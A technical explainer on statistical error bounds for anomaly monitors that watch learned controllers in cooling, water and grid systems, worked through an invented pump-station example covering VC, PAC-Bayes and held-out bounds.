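# Statistical guarantees for anomaly detectors that monitor learned controllers in critical infrastructure

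## Learned controllers, their monitors and what a statistical guarantee says

Power grids, water networks and data-centre cooling systems run largely under automatic control, in which a program reads sensors and sets pumps, valves, fans or switches. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the rule that the program follows, but a learned controller gets its rule from data. Nobody can tell from such a rule what the controller will do in every situation, so an operator may add a monitor, a second program that raises an alarm when operation looks abnormal. A statistical guarantee for the monitor is a proved limit on how often it will err in future, computed from its performance on past records. These systems rarely go wrong, so the records contain many examples of normal operation and very few of the abnormal operation that the monitor is meant to detect.

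### From written rules to learned ones

Data-centre cooling shows the difference between the two kinds of controller. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes air-cooled halls where a building management system calculates how much air the fans should supply. It uses a few inputs, including the servers' power draw, the temperature in the cold aisle where they take in air, and the pressure difference between the cold and hot aisles. The logic is often close to linear, and an engineer can calculate by hand the airflow for a given set of readings.

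The learned replacement is a policy, a function that maps the full set of sensor readings to an airflow setpoint and is typically a deep neural network. Meta trained its policy by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, in a physics-based simulator instead of the live building. The simulator computes temperatures and energy use from the weather, the server load and the building's construction. Starting from real historical conditions, the training program tried different airflows, kept the pairs of condition and action that earned the best reward, and refitted the policy to them.

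Meta let the policy set the airflow directly in one pilot region from 2021, and reports average savings there of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, but the savings it quotes are still from the pilot. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may be a poor guide to other operators' sites. According to a review of the field in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres is at an early stage. Meta may be ahead of other operators, but the only evidence for the claim about its fleet is the company's own account.

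Google handed over control of data centre cooling earlier, in 2018, but it is not entirely clear what kind of controller it installed. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) called it reinforcement learning. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes neural networks that predict, every five minutes, how different combinations of actions would change energy use. The system then picks the combination predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. That could equally be predictive control, in which an optimiser chooses actions using a model's forecasts, and for this reason *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning. The label matters little for monitoring, because either way the controller's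 actions depend on networks fitted to data.

*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes a water treatment plant at Hwaseong, run by the Korean public water corporation K-water, that uses learned models but no reinforcement learning. Fairly ordinary models (random forests, boosted trees, nearest neighbours) learn from one to three years of data. Every one to five minutes, they produce new settings for valves, chemical doses and equipment schedules across all eight treatment processes. To dose coagulant, for instance, the software sorts the raw water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, turbidity and conductivity, then predicts the injection rate.

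Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, dates the start of operations to 2022 and the plant's certificate to late 2025. It is less clear how far the technology has spread beyond Hwaseong. Shin's slides refer to 43 plants established nationwide, but Blue Dot Network presents the savings from an expansion to 43 plants as a projection. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announces a similar project with autonomous operation at the city's Myeongjang plant.

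On the transmission grid, learned controllers so far only advise human operators. Much of the research concerns topology control, which means changing the connections inside substations so that power flows around an overloaded line. Even a small test network allows a very large number of such changes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works well on the standard simulated benchmarks, but adds that operators must also be able to audit its recommendations. The European project AI4REALNET envisages everything from full human control to full AI control, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. However, the project page for the resulting software, *AINETUS*, describes tools that extend the judgement of control-room staff. LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts the page, lists the software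 at the "sandbox" stage. Its contributors include two European transmission operators, RTE and TenneT. In September LF Energy (2026) scheduled a talk on agents that learn how to relieve the grid after a fault. These agents are also meant for decision support and are trained on a benchmark network.

### Controller, monitor and fallback

The learned controller usually sends its commands directly to the plant, while the monitor computes a score from the sensor readings and often the commands too. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and a fallback takes over, which may be a simpler controller, a shutdown, or a person. One version of this is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complicated one. The survey of reinforcement learning describes a similar arrangement in live trials on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The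 learner adjusted the targets of a trusted controller, and whenever it could find no action that it predicted would be safe, the incumbent controller resumed control of the plant.

Google's 2018 system had several such layers. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against constraints the operators had written. The on-site control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the older on-site rules would resume. Most of these checks need no statistics because they only test whether a command is within a written limit. A statistical monitor is for cases where each reading is acceptable on its own but the combination is wrong, and nobody can write down a limit that would catch it.

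The fallback needs as much scrutiny as the controller. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a robot must always take some action, even when its monitor has flagged the learned part as unreliable, and that the emergency action can create hazards of its own, as when a delivery drone lands on a busy road. Switching off a pump is also hazardous if a hospital depends on the pressure. The fallback also needs time to work, so a fair count of a monitor's errors must treat an alarm that comes too late to prevent damage as a missed alarm.

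### What the monitor looks for

"Abnormal" can mean at least three things, and a guarantee about one of them does not carry over to the others.

A monitor for unusual inputs compares current readings with the controller's training data, either by distance or by how probable the readings are under a model of that data. Engineers call a reading that fails this comparison out-of-distribution, although Sinha and colleagues note that the term has no generally agreed definition. In a water network, such a reading might come from a pattern of demand not seen in any earlier summer.

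Behaviour is unusual here when the plant does not respond as its model predicts. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, discusses an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline under the control of a neural network. The mathematical proof that the vehicle is safe assumes that it responds to each command within a stated margin of the model's prediction. A strong current can break that assumption, so the monitor estimates, while the vehicle is under way, how likely it is that each assumption of the proof still holds. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer covers the situation, though the vehicle may still be safe.

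The most direct approach is to predict failure before it happens. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) start from a written safety requirement, predict the system's path over the next stretch of time and compute the smallest margin by which the path stays inside the requirement. For a water main, the requirement might be a minimum pressure, and the margin would be the lowest predicted pressure over the next half hour minus that minimum. A margin of zero or less means a predicted violation. The method needs a good predictor and trustworthy readings of the system's state, and Lin and colleagues assume the readings are free of error.

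Lin and colleagues show in simulation that unusual inputs do not always cause failures, because a controller can cope with conditions it never met in training. Sinha and colleagues add that a model can fail under unchanged conditions if an input was rare in its data. A proved limit on how often a detector misses unusual inputs therefore does not limit how often it misses a coming failure. Similarly, a plant that "has anomaly detection" may not be monitoring its learned controller. At K-water, the detector that Shin describes monitors the vibration of pumps and motors for faults such as worn bearings and misaligned shafts. This is useful, but it checks the machinery, not the dosing models. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes a component that predicts when the AI agent itself will fail. The partners are still testing the AINETUS software within the project, which runs to March 2027.

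### An invented pump controller

The following example and its figures are invented. A water company lets a learned controller set the speed of the pumps that supply one part of its network. A monitor reads nine features computed from the sensors, such as outlet pressure, flow, tank level and motor current. It uses a linear rule, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. The fallback is a level switch that starts the pumps when the tank runs low and stops them when it is full.

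The company has records of 5,000 normal hours and 60 abnormal episodes. An episode is a stretch of operation that engineers judged as a whole, and they labelled it abnormal if they thought in hindsight that the fallback should have taken over. The company expects about two abnormal episodes a year.

The normal hours cover about seven months, so some season is missing. At two a year, 60 abnormal episodes would take thirty years to collect, far longer than any learned controller has been running. Most of the 60 must therefore come from before the learned controller was installed, from other pumping stations, or from deliberate tests.

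### Error rates and the assumptions behind them

The miss rate is the share of abnormal episodes in which the monitor raises no alarm in time. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal episodes in which it raises an alarm. A monitor can bring either rate to zero by always or never raising an alarm, so a limit on one rate means little without a limit on the other. If the company treats each normal hour as an episode, a false-alarm rate of 1% comes to about 88 false alarms a year, compared with two real events.

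Statisticians need an assumption to infer the rates in future operation from the rates in the file. The most common one is that episodes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. A weaker assumption is that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because dealing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace. The pump company's episodes would not satisfy even this weaker assumption if, for example, later ones were milder because the company had replaced its valves along the way.

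Successive sensor readings are far from i.i.d. Sinha and colleagues observe that the inputs within one run of a robot depend on each other, for example because the weather usually stays the same throughout a trip. Pressures taken a second apart are dependent too. An abnormal episode with 3,000 readings therefore counts as one example, so the company has 60 examples rather than 180,000.

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution the data came from and the distribution in operation. Sinha and colleagues distinguish several forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a heatwave raises demand. In a label shift, only the proportions change, as when the company gets four abnormal episodes a year instead of two but each kind looks the same as before. A label shift does not change either error rate, because each is a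 share within its own group. The most troublesome case is concept shift, where the underlying process changes, perhaps because a new type of pump draws a different current at the same flow.

A controller can also cause a shift through its own actions. If the data came from a drone whose controller kept wide safety margins, and a new controller flies the route with narrower ones, the drone will get into situations that the data never covered. The pump company has the same problem with every episode recorded before it began using its learned controller.

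### One guarantee, taken apart

Suppose a consultant tells the company: "with 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most 5%". There are two percentages in this sentence, and they refer to different things. The 5% is about abnormal episodes, of which the monitor may miss one in twenty in the long run. The 95% is about the procedure by which the consultant arrived at the limit. Write $m$ for the monitor's true miss rate, $S$ for the sample of recorded abnormal episodes, and $U(S)$ for the upper limit that the consultant computes from them. The mathematical claim is

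$$\Pr_{S}\big[\, m \le U(S) \,\big] \ge 0.95,$$

and for this company's sample $U(S)$ came out at 5%.

The 60 sampled episodes are random, and so is the limit computed from them. The monitor, with its nine weights and its threshold, is fixed, as are the distribution of abnormal episodes and the true miss rate $m$, which nobody knows. If a thousand water companies with identical monitors each drew their own 60 episodes from the same source and applied the same recipe, on average at least 950 of them would get a true limit. The others would have drawn a run of easy episodes and could not tell this from their records. Once a company has drawn its sample, its limit is either right or wrong, so the claim does not mean "there is a 95% chance that our monitor misses at most 5%".

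Such a number can come from a small calculation. Suppose the monitor catches all 60 episodes. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, and a higher miss rate would make the chance lower still. A miss rate above 5% would thus produce this result less than one time in twenty, which is what 95% confidence requires. The argument would fail with 58 episodes and no misses, or with a single miss among the 60.

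The calculation, which multiplies 0.95 by itself 60 times, assumes that the episodes are independent, that the engineers' labels are correct, and that future abnormal episodes will come from the same source as the recorded ones. Twelve episodes caused by one faulty valve would provide far less evidence than twelve independent ones. Assuming the same source is also a strong assumption when the records cover thirty years. Even if all three assumptions hold, the 5% is an average over every kind of abnormal episode. A monitor that always misses one particular fault can still meet the limit if that fault accounts for fewer than one in twenty abnormal episodes.

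The guarantee also assumes that the monitor was fixed before it was tested on the 60 episodes. If the company used those same episodes to choose the nine weights and the threshold, a clean record is much weaker evidence, because the weights were chosen to catch those episodes. To avoid this problem, the company has to keep some of the 60 episodes out of the fitting or use a limit that accounts for that choice.

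## Theory: bounds from the complexity of the detector, and structural risk minimisation

A limit that accounts for the choice of weights has to allow for the number of detectors the company could have chosen. The more there were, the more likely that one did well on the 60 episodes by luck.

### A finite list of detectors

It is easiest to begin with one detector that the company fixed in advance. As before, $m$ is its true miss rate. Write $\hat m$ for the share of the $n$ recorded abnormal episodes that it misses. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the record makes the detector look better than it is by $\varepsilon$ or more:

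$$\Pr[\,m - \hat m \ge \varepsilon\,] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the form that Joseph, Velez and Roy (2018), in *Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, use for classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$m \le \hat m + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 60 episodes and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the added term is 0.16. For the false-alarm rate, it is 0.017 with 5,000 normal hours.

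For a monitor that catches all 60 episodes, the direct calculation gave a limit of 5%, much better than the 16% from Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to cover every possible miss rate, including rates near one half, where the observed share varies most from sample to sample. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, compares the number of samples needed. Showing that an event absent from the sample has a probability below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples, while estimating any probability to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

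Now let the company choose among $K$ detectors after seeing the data. Blohm's example is a plant where an engineer wants to know how often the pressure exceeds 5 and, from the same sample, how often it exceeds 6. Each estimate goes wrong with probability at most $\delta$, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most $2\delta$. Statisticians call this step the union bound. For $K$ detectors, the company can give each one a failure chance of $\delta/K$, and then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every detector $f$ on the list satisfies

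$$m(f) \le \hat m(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since this bound holds for all $K$ detectors at once, it holds for whichever one the company picks, no matter how long its engineers studied the data first. Having more candidates loosens the bound only modestly, because $K$ enters through its logarithm. With a thousand candidates, the added term is 0.29 at 60 episodes and 0.031 at 5,000 hours.

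Every monitor that runs on a computer comes from a finite list. The pump monitor has ten adjustable numbers: nine weights and a threshold. If the software stores each in 8 bits, there are $2^{80}$ possible monitors, and the added term is 0.70 for misses and 0.076 for false alarms. With 32 bits per number, the terms rise to 1.37 and 0.15. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so an upper limit of 137% excludes nothing. But the extra bits hardly change what the monitor can do, so the number of possible settings is a crude measure of its ability to fit the records by luck.

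### Infinitely many detectors: the VC dimension

In the 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure, which is the number of different patterns of alarms that the family of detectors can produce on a given set of episodes. Many settings of the weights raise exactly the same alarms on those episodes, so they don't need to be counted separately.

A family of detectors shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing them into "alarm" and "no alarm", some detector in the family produces that division. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2024) defines the VC dimension as the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. With two features, each episode is a point in a plane and a linear rule is a straight line with the alarms on one side. A line can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways. No line can separate one diagonal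 pair of a square's corners from the other, and lines cannot shatter any other arrangement of four points either, so the VC dimension is 3. A linear rule on $d$ features has VC dimension $d+1$, so the pump monitor, with nine features, has VC dimension 10. A traditional alarm panel, with a separate upper limit for each feature, is only slightly simpler by this measure. Blohm proves that $k$ such limits have VC dimension $k$, so the panel has VC dimension 9.

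Vapnik's bound, in the 1995 form that Joseph and colleagues reproduce, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every detector in a family of VC dimension $h$:

$$\text{error} \le \text{sample error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right) - \ln\frac{\delta}{4}}{n}}.$$

The company can apply the bound once to the normal hours and once to the abnormal episodes, treating each as a sample from its own distribution. For the 5,000 normal hours, $h(\ln(2n/h)+1)$ is $10 \times (\ln 1000 + 1)$, or about 79, and the confidence term adds 4.4. Dividing the sum by 5,000 and taking the square root gives 0.13. For the 60 abnormal episodes, the two terms are 34.8 and 4.4, and dividing their sum by 60 and taking the square root gives 0.81.

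A monitor with no false alarms on record therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 13%, which could still mean about three false alarms a day. The bound on misses is weaker, and allows a monitor that caught all 60 abnormal episodes to miss four out of five in future. To bring the added term for misses down to 0.05, the company would need about 42,000 abnormal episodes, which would take some 21,000 years at two a year. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (Simeone, 2018) repeats a list of signs that a task suits machine learning. Catching rare failures in a water network lacks at least two of them, since large data sets don't exist and can't be created, and the task doesn't tolerate errors.

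The bound is this loose partly because it assumes so little. It has to hold for every distribution of episodes, however awkward, and for every detector in the family, including ones nobody would install. When the chosen detector makes no errors at all on the sample, a sharper result is available. Blohm reworks a textbook proof to keep track of its constants and finds that a sample of size $n$ is large enough if

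$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon\ln 2}\left[\ln\frac1\delta + h\ln(2n) - \ln\left(1-e^{-n\varepsilon/8}\right)\right].$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every detector in the family that makes no errors on such a sample then has a true error rate below $\varepsilon$. For the pump monitor that raised no false alarms in 5,000 normal hours, this lowers the upper bound on the false-alarm rate from 13% to about 5.5%. For the 60 abnormal episodes, no $\varepsilon$ below one satisfies the inequality.

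### Structural risk minimisation

Greater complexity loosens the bound, so the company might do better with a simpler monitor. Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this idea into a procedure called structural risk minimisation. Joseph and colleagues note that the usual approach, picking the detector with the lowest sample error, suits only samples that are large relative to the complexity of the detector family. With few data, they recommend minimising the whole bound, including its complexity term.

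Before looking at the data, the engineers arrange the candidate detectors in nested families, each containing the one before. In each family, they find the detector with the lowest sample error and add the family's complexity penalty to that error. They then install the detector with the lowest sum.

The table applies this to the pump company's misses. The miss counts are invented. In every family, the engineers tune the rule to the same false-alarm rate on the normal hours. We calculate the penalties from Vapnik's formula with $n = 60$. Four bounds must hold at once, so we allow each one a quarter of the 5% failure chance.

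| Family of rules | VC dimension | Sample miss rate | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outlet pressure alone | 2 | 0.30 (18 of 60) | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Weighted sum of three features | 4 | 0.15 (9 of 60) | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Weighted sum of all nine features | 10 | 0.05 (3 of 60) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Nine features, their squares and products | 55 | 0.00 (0 of 60) | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The procedure selects the three-feature rule, which missed nine recorded episodes, over the quadratic rule, which missed none. The quadratic rule has 55 adjustable numbers, so its perfect record on only 60 abnormal episodes is weak evidence that it will detect new ones. The choice therefore guards against overfitting, but the upper limit on the chosen rule's miss rate is 77%, which no certifier would accept.

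Stamouli, Chatzipantazis and Pappas (2023), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Learning Nonlinear Dynamics*, set out what the theory promises about the choice itself. Their version measures complexity by how well a family can fit random labels on the actual data (its Rademacher complexity). With high probability, the selected classifier's true error is at most

$$\min_{f}\left(\text{error}(f) + 2\varepsilon_{k(f)}\right),$$

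where the minimum runs over all classifiers in all the families and $\varepsilon_{k(f)}$ is the width of the bound for the smallest family that contains $f$. The result is nearly as good as if somebody had revealed the right family in advance. It does not follow that the error is low, because every family on the list may be a poor one.

With 60 episodes, even the guarantee about the choice of rule is vacuous. The width $\varepsilon_k$ includes a term $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2n)}$ that does not depend on complexity. At $n=60$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term alone is 0.57, and twice that exceeds 1. It is still reasonable for the company to prefer simple rules, but the theorem does not justify that preference here.

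The preference may still be useful, because the bound's absolute size does not matter for choosing among candidates if it ranks them correctly. Stamouli and colleagues applied their method to models that predict how a physical system moves. They found the bounds too loose to estimate the error, but the bounds rose and fell with it from one family to the next.

Most practitioners would nevertheless rank the candidates on validation data, which are episodes kept out of the fitting. Suppose the company fits its four rules on 30 abnormal episodes and compares them on the other 30. The four fitted rules then form a finite list with $K=4$, so the added term is 0.27 for each rule, whether it has two adjustable numbers or 55. That is about half the smallest penalty in the table. The drawback is that the company has only 30 episodes to fit the rules on. The section on held-out data covers this in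 detail.

### Two error rates instead of one

Textbook versions of these bounds usually concern the total error, the share of all episodes that the detector gets wrong. Total error is a bad target when failures are rare. If two of a year's 8,760 hourly episodes are abnormal, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a total error of about 0.02%. A monitor that catches both failures but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes has a total error of about 1%. Minimising total error would therefore lead the company to choose the first monitor, which misses both failures.

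The formula in Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023), in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators*, explains why. They write the total risk as the error rate on normal cases times the share of normal cases, plus the error rate on anomalies times the share of anomalies. Their estimates of this total approach the truth at a rate that contains the terms

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{normal}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{normal}}}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\pi_{\text{abnormal}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{abnormal}}}},$$

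where each $\pi$ is the share of that kind of case in operation and each $n$ the number of labelled examples. For the pump company the normal term is about 0.014 and the abnormal one about 0.00003. The company could thus have a rather precise estimate of its total error while knowing next to nothing about its miss rate. Le and colleagues treat the shares as known or estimated, and a user could replace them with costs, so that a missed failure counts as much as several thousand false alarms. But the abnormal term then grows by the same factor, and the lack of data shows up again.

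Neyman–Pearson classification treats the two error rates separately. The user sets a ceiling $\alpha$ on one rate and, among the detectors that respect it, looks for the one that minimises the other. Clayton Scott and Robert Nowak worked out much of the learning theory in the mid-2000s. For families of finite VC dimension, *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) states that, with high probability, the constrained rate is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon_0$ and the other rate is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the best that the family can achieve.

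Suppose the ceiling $\alpha$ applies to false alarms, and let $f^*$ be the detector with the lowest true miss rate among those that respect it. $f^*$ is unknown, but it does not depend on the sample, so by Hoeffding's inequality its false-alarm rate on the 5,000 hours is at most $\alpha + 0.017$. The company therefore considers all detectors with a sample rate up to $\alpha + 0.017$ and picks the one that misses the fewest of the 60 abnormal episodes. By Vapnik's bound, the chosen detector's true false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 0.017 + 0.13$, so $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.15. Since $f^*$ was among the candidates, the chosen detector misses no more of the 60 episodes than $f^*$ does. Its true miss rate can then exceed that of $f^*$ by at most $0.16 + 0.81$, so $\varepsilon_1$ is about 0.97. The argument uses four inequalities that can each fail with probability 5%, so the confidence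 is only 80%.

The ceiling on false alarms is usable, but the guarantee about misses is not. Setting the ceiling on misses instead would not help, because the slack would still depend on the 60 failure episodes. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) relies on the same type of bound, whose width for each kind of episode shrinks with the square root of that kind's sample size, so more normal hours would not compensate for the shortage of failures.

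An operator may also object to the slack $\varepsilon_0$, since it could allow a true rate of 16% under a ceiling of 1%. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) imposes a stricter limit on the error rate in the sample, so that the true rate stays below $\alpha$ with high probability. The method replaces the plain count of errors with a convex loss, which a computer can minimise reliably, and the other error rate then rises only slightly. According to the 2015 paper on high-dimensional settings, a method that minimises the plain count of sample errors cannot guarantee both that the ceiling holds with high probability and that the excess in the other rate vanishes as data accumulate.

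### Learning the normal region

If the abnormal episodes are too few to learn from, the company could ignore them and learn what normal operation looks like. A minimum-volume set is the smallest region, within some family of regions, that contains a chosen share of the normal data, say 99%. The monitor raises an alarm whenever an episode falls outside this region. Scott and Nowak also developed bounds for this problem, and the uniform bounds above also apply to regions in place of detectors. If a region from a family of low VC dimension contains nearly all of 5,000 normal hours, it will contain nearly all future normal hours from the same source.

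The one-class support vector machine is a widely used method of this kind. It transforms the training data, which allows curved boundaries, and then finds the boundary that separates most of the data from the origin with the largest margin. In 2001, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved an upper bound on the probability that a new point from the same source falls outside a slightly enlarged version of the learned region. Le and colleagues list related methods that use a spherical or elliptical boundary, or several spheres.

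These bounds all concern false alarms. A miss is an abnormal episode that falls inside the region, and normal data contain no information about how often this happens. Preferring the smallest region amounts to assuming that failures spread evenly over the space of possible readings. In a pump station they probably do not, because a failing valve may produce readings very close to normal ones. Le and colleagues also object to the usual assumption that the unlabelled training data are all normal, which is rarely true in practice. They cite evidence that even a few labelled anomalies can greatly improve detection, so the 60 episodes are worth using even if they cannot support a guarantee.

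### Requirements that unfold over time

Engineers often state normal behaviour as a requirement over time, for example that whenever the pressure drops below 3 bar, it must be back above 4 bar within ten minutes. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. If engineers leave the numbers 3, 4 and 10 open, the formula becomes a template, and a program can fill in the tightest numbers that fit the recorded data. A monitor can then use the finished formula to raise an alarm when operation violates it.

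Blohm uses the VC dimension of the template to work out how many records are needed before such a formula can be trusted. Each record is a full run of the system and, like an episode, counts as one example. Simple templates need few records. A template that only requires two quantities to stay within limits throughout the run has a VC dimension of at most 2, no matter how long the run is. If the timing is also left open, the dimension can be infinite. Even the template "at some point before time $\tau$ the signal exceeds $a$", with both $\tau$ and $a$ open, can shatter arbitrarily large sets of signals if the signals may fluctuate without limit.

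The remedy is to assume that the signals are piecewise constant and change at most a fixed number of times, which holds automatically for a sensor that reports at regular intervals. If $\zeta$ is the number of stretches over which nothing relevant changes, the VC dimension is at most

$$2(m+k)\,\log_2\!\Big(8e\big[(q+3)\zeta + (4\ell-3)\zeta^2\big]\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of open limits, $k$ the number of open times, $q$ the number of distinct inequalities in the formula and $\ell$ the number of temporal operators, such as "always" or "eventually". The dimension grows in proportion to the number of open parameters but only logarithmically with the number of changes, so a longer or more finely sampled record increases it only slightly.

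Combined with the sample-size formula for error-free detectors, this gives a guarantee for every formula in the template at once. If a formula holds in all $n$ recorded runs, a new run from the same source violates it with probability less than $\varepsilon$. In the pump example, if the company's template has one limit for the pressure and one for the tank level, and normal operation stayed within both limits in all 5,000 hours, the false-alarm rate is at most 1.2% with 95% confidence, or about 108 false alarms a year. For the template that requires pressure to recover in time, with one reading a minute, the bound on the VC dimension is 111, and 5,000 hours are not enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 50%.

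Blohm tried the method on a small neural network that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in simulation. To guarantee a violation rate below 1% with 99% confidence, the template with two limits needed 6,824 simulated runs, which took about two minutes of computing. A template about recovery after a disturbance, with a VC dimension of up to 247, needed 1,038,007 runs and several hours. Blohm then made the controller take random actions with slowly rising probability, and applied a standard statistical test to the stream of violations. None of the formulas led to a false detection in any of the 20 test sequences. With the two-limit formula, the test detected the change by the time about 1.5% of actions were random, even in the worst case. With one of the recovery formulas, the test missed the change in 17 of the 20 sequences, although that formula had the same guarantee. The guarantee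 covers only normal runs, so it could not be used to tell this formula from the useful ones.

When the exercise was repeated with a tenth of the data, the simple formula produced false detections in nearly every sequence, so the sample size required by the bound was not far larger than necessary. The recovery formulas still worked well, and Blohm concludes that the bound for complex templates is conservative.

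This approach suits testing before installation better than learning from a plant's records, because a simulator can supply a million runs. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) similarly uses a VC-based sample size to certify that a system will probably remain in its safe region at the next step. It guarantees that for at least a share $1-\alpha_1$ of states, the probability of staying safe is at least $1-\alpha_2$. The sample must be large enough for a tolerance of $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, so setting both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to 1% means sampling for a tolerance of one in ten thousand. *pacSTL* (2025) uses sets that contain the system's future states with a stated probability, rather than the VC dimension, to calculate a range for the margin by which a temporal requirement holds.

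### PAC-Bayes bounds and neural networks

A VC bound applies the same complexity penalty to every detector in the family. Before they see the data, engineers often have a good idea of which detectors are plausible, perhaps because they have fitted similar monitors at other stations. PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s, use that knowledge.

The company first chooses a distribution $P$ over detectors without looking at its sample. After seeing the sample it chooses a second distribution $Q$, concentrated on detectors that did well. In a common version, with a constant due to Andreas Maurer, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$:

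$$\text{error}(Q) \le \text{sample error}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far the posterior distribution over detectors, $Q$, is from the prior, $P$. Both errors are averages over detectors drawn from $Q$, so the guarantee applies to a monitor that draws its weights at random from $Q$, not to one with fixed weights.

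With a divergence of 5 and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.30 for 60 episodes and 0.026 for 10,000. A divergence of 5 corresponds roughly to picking one detector out of 150 equally plausible ones, since $e^5$ is about 148. If $P$ and $Q$ are bell-shaped distributions over the weights with the same spread, their centres can be a little over three standard deviations apart. At 60 episodes, 0.30 is far better than the VC bound's 0.81, but the improvement depends entirely on a good guess made in advance. If the sensible weights for this station are far from those at the others, the divergence will be large and the advantage will disappear.

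PAC-Bayes bounds also gave the first useful guarantees for neural networks of realistic size. The VC dimension of a network tends to grow with its number of weights, so Vapnik's formula is vacuous for networks with hundreds of thousands of weights at any sample size an operator could collect. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained networks of that size to tell apart two groups of handwritten digits. They proved error limits of roughly 16% to 22%, which were not vacuous but were several times the measured error of about 3%. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models by compressing the trained weights and using the compressed size in bits as the measure of complexity, a refinement of the counting argument for finite lists.

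Those results rest on tens of thousands of examples or more. Robotics researchers have trained failure predictors directly on PAC-Bayes bounds, in settings where they could generate failures at will. The pump company has only 60 episodes, which restricts its choice of monitor much more. If it accepts an added term of 0.3 for the miss rate, the finite-list bound allows it to choose among about 2,500 monitors, which leaves about 11 bits to specify nine weights and a threshold.

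## Theory: bounds from held-out data and conformal calibration

Bounds based on complexity get looser as the set of monitors the company could have chosen grows. The engineers can avoid this by fitting a monitor on some of the records, freezing it and testing it on the rest. Because they test only one monitor, the bound on its miss rate does not depend on whether it is a single pressure threshold or a neural network with a million weights.

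### Testing a finished monitor

The consultant's calculation for 60 episodes works for any number. A frozen monitor with a true miss rate of $m$ catches all $n$ test episodes with probability $(1-m)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the upper limit after a clean record. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$m \le 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

If a detector catches 60 of 60 episodes, the 95% confidence upper bound on its miss rate is 4.9%, which rounds to the consultant's 5%. The bound is 9.5% if it catches 30 of 30.

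A monitor that misses $k$ episodes gets a limit from the same reasoning. The limit is now the miss rate at which the chance of $k$ or fewer misses falls to $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}m^i(1-m)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934. For 60 test episodes, the limit is 7.7% with one miss, 10.1% with two and 12.4% with three. The nine-feature rule in the table above also missed three of 60, but its limit from Vapnik's formula was 87%, because the engineers had fitted it to those same episodes.

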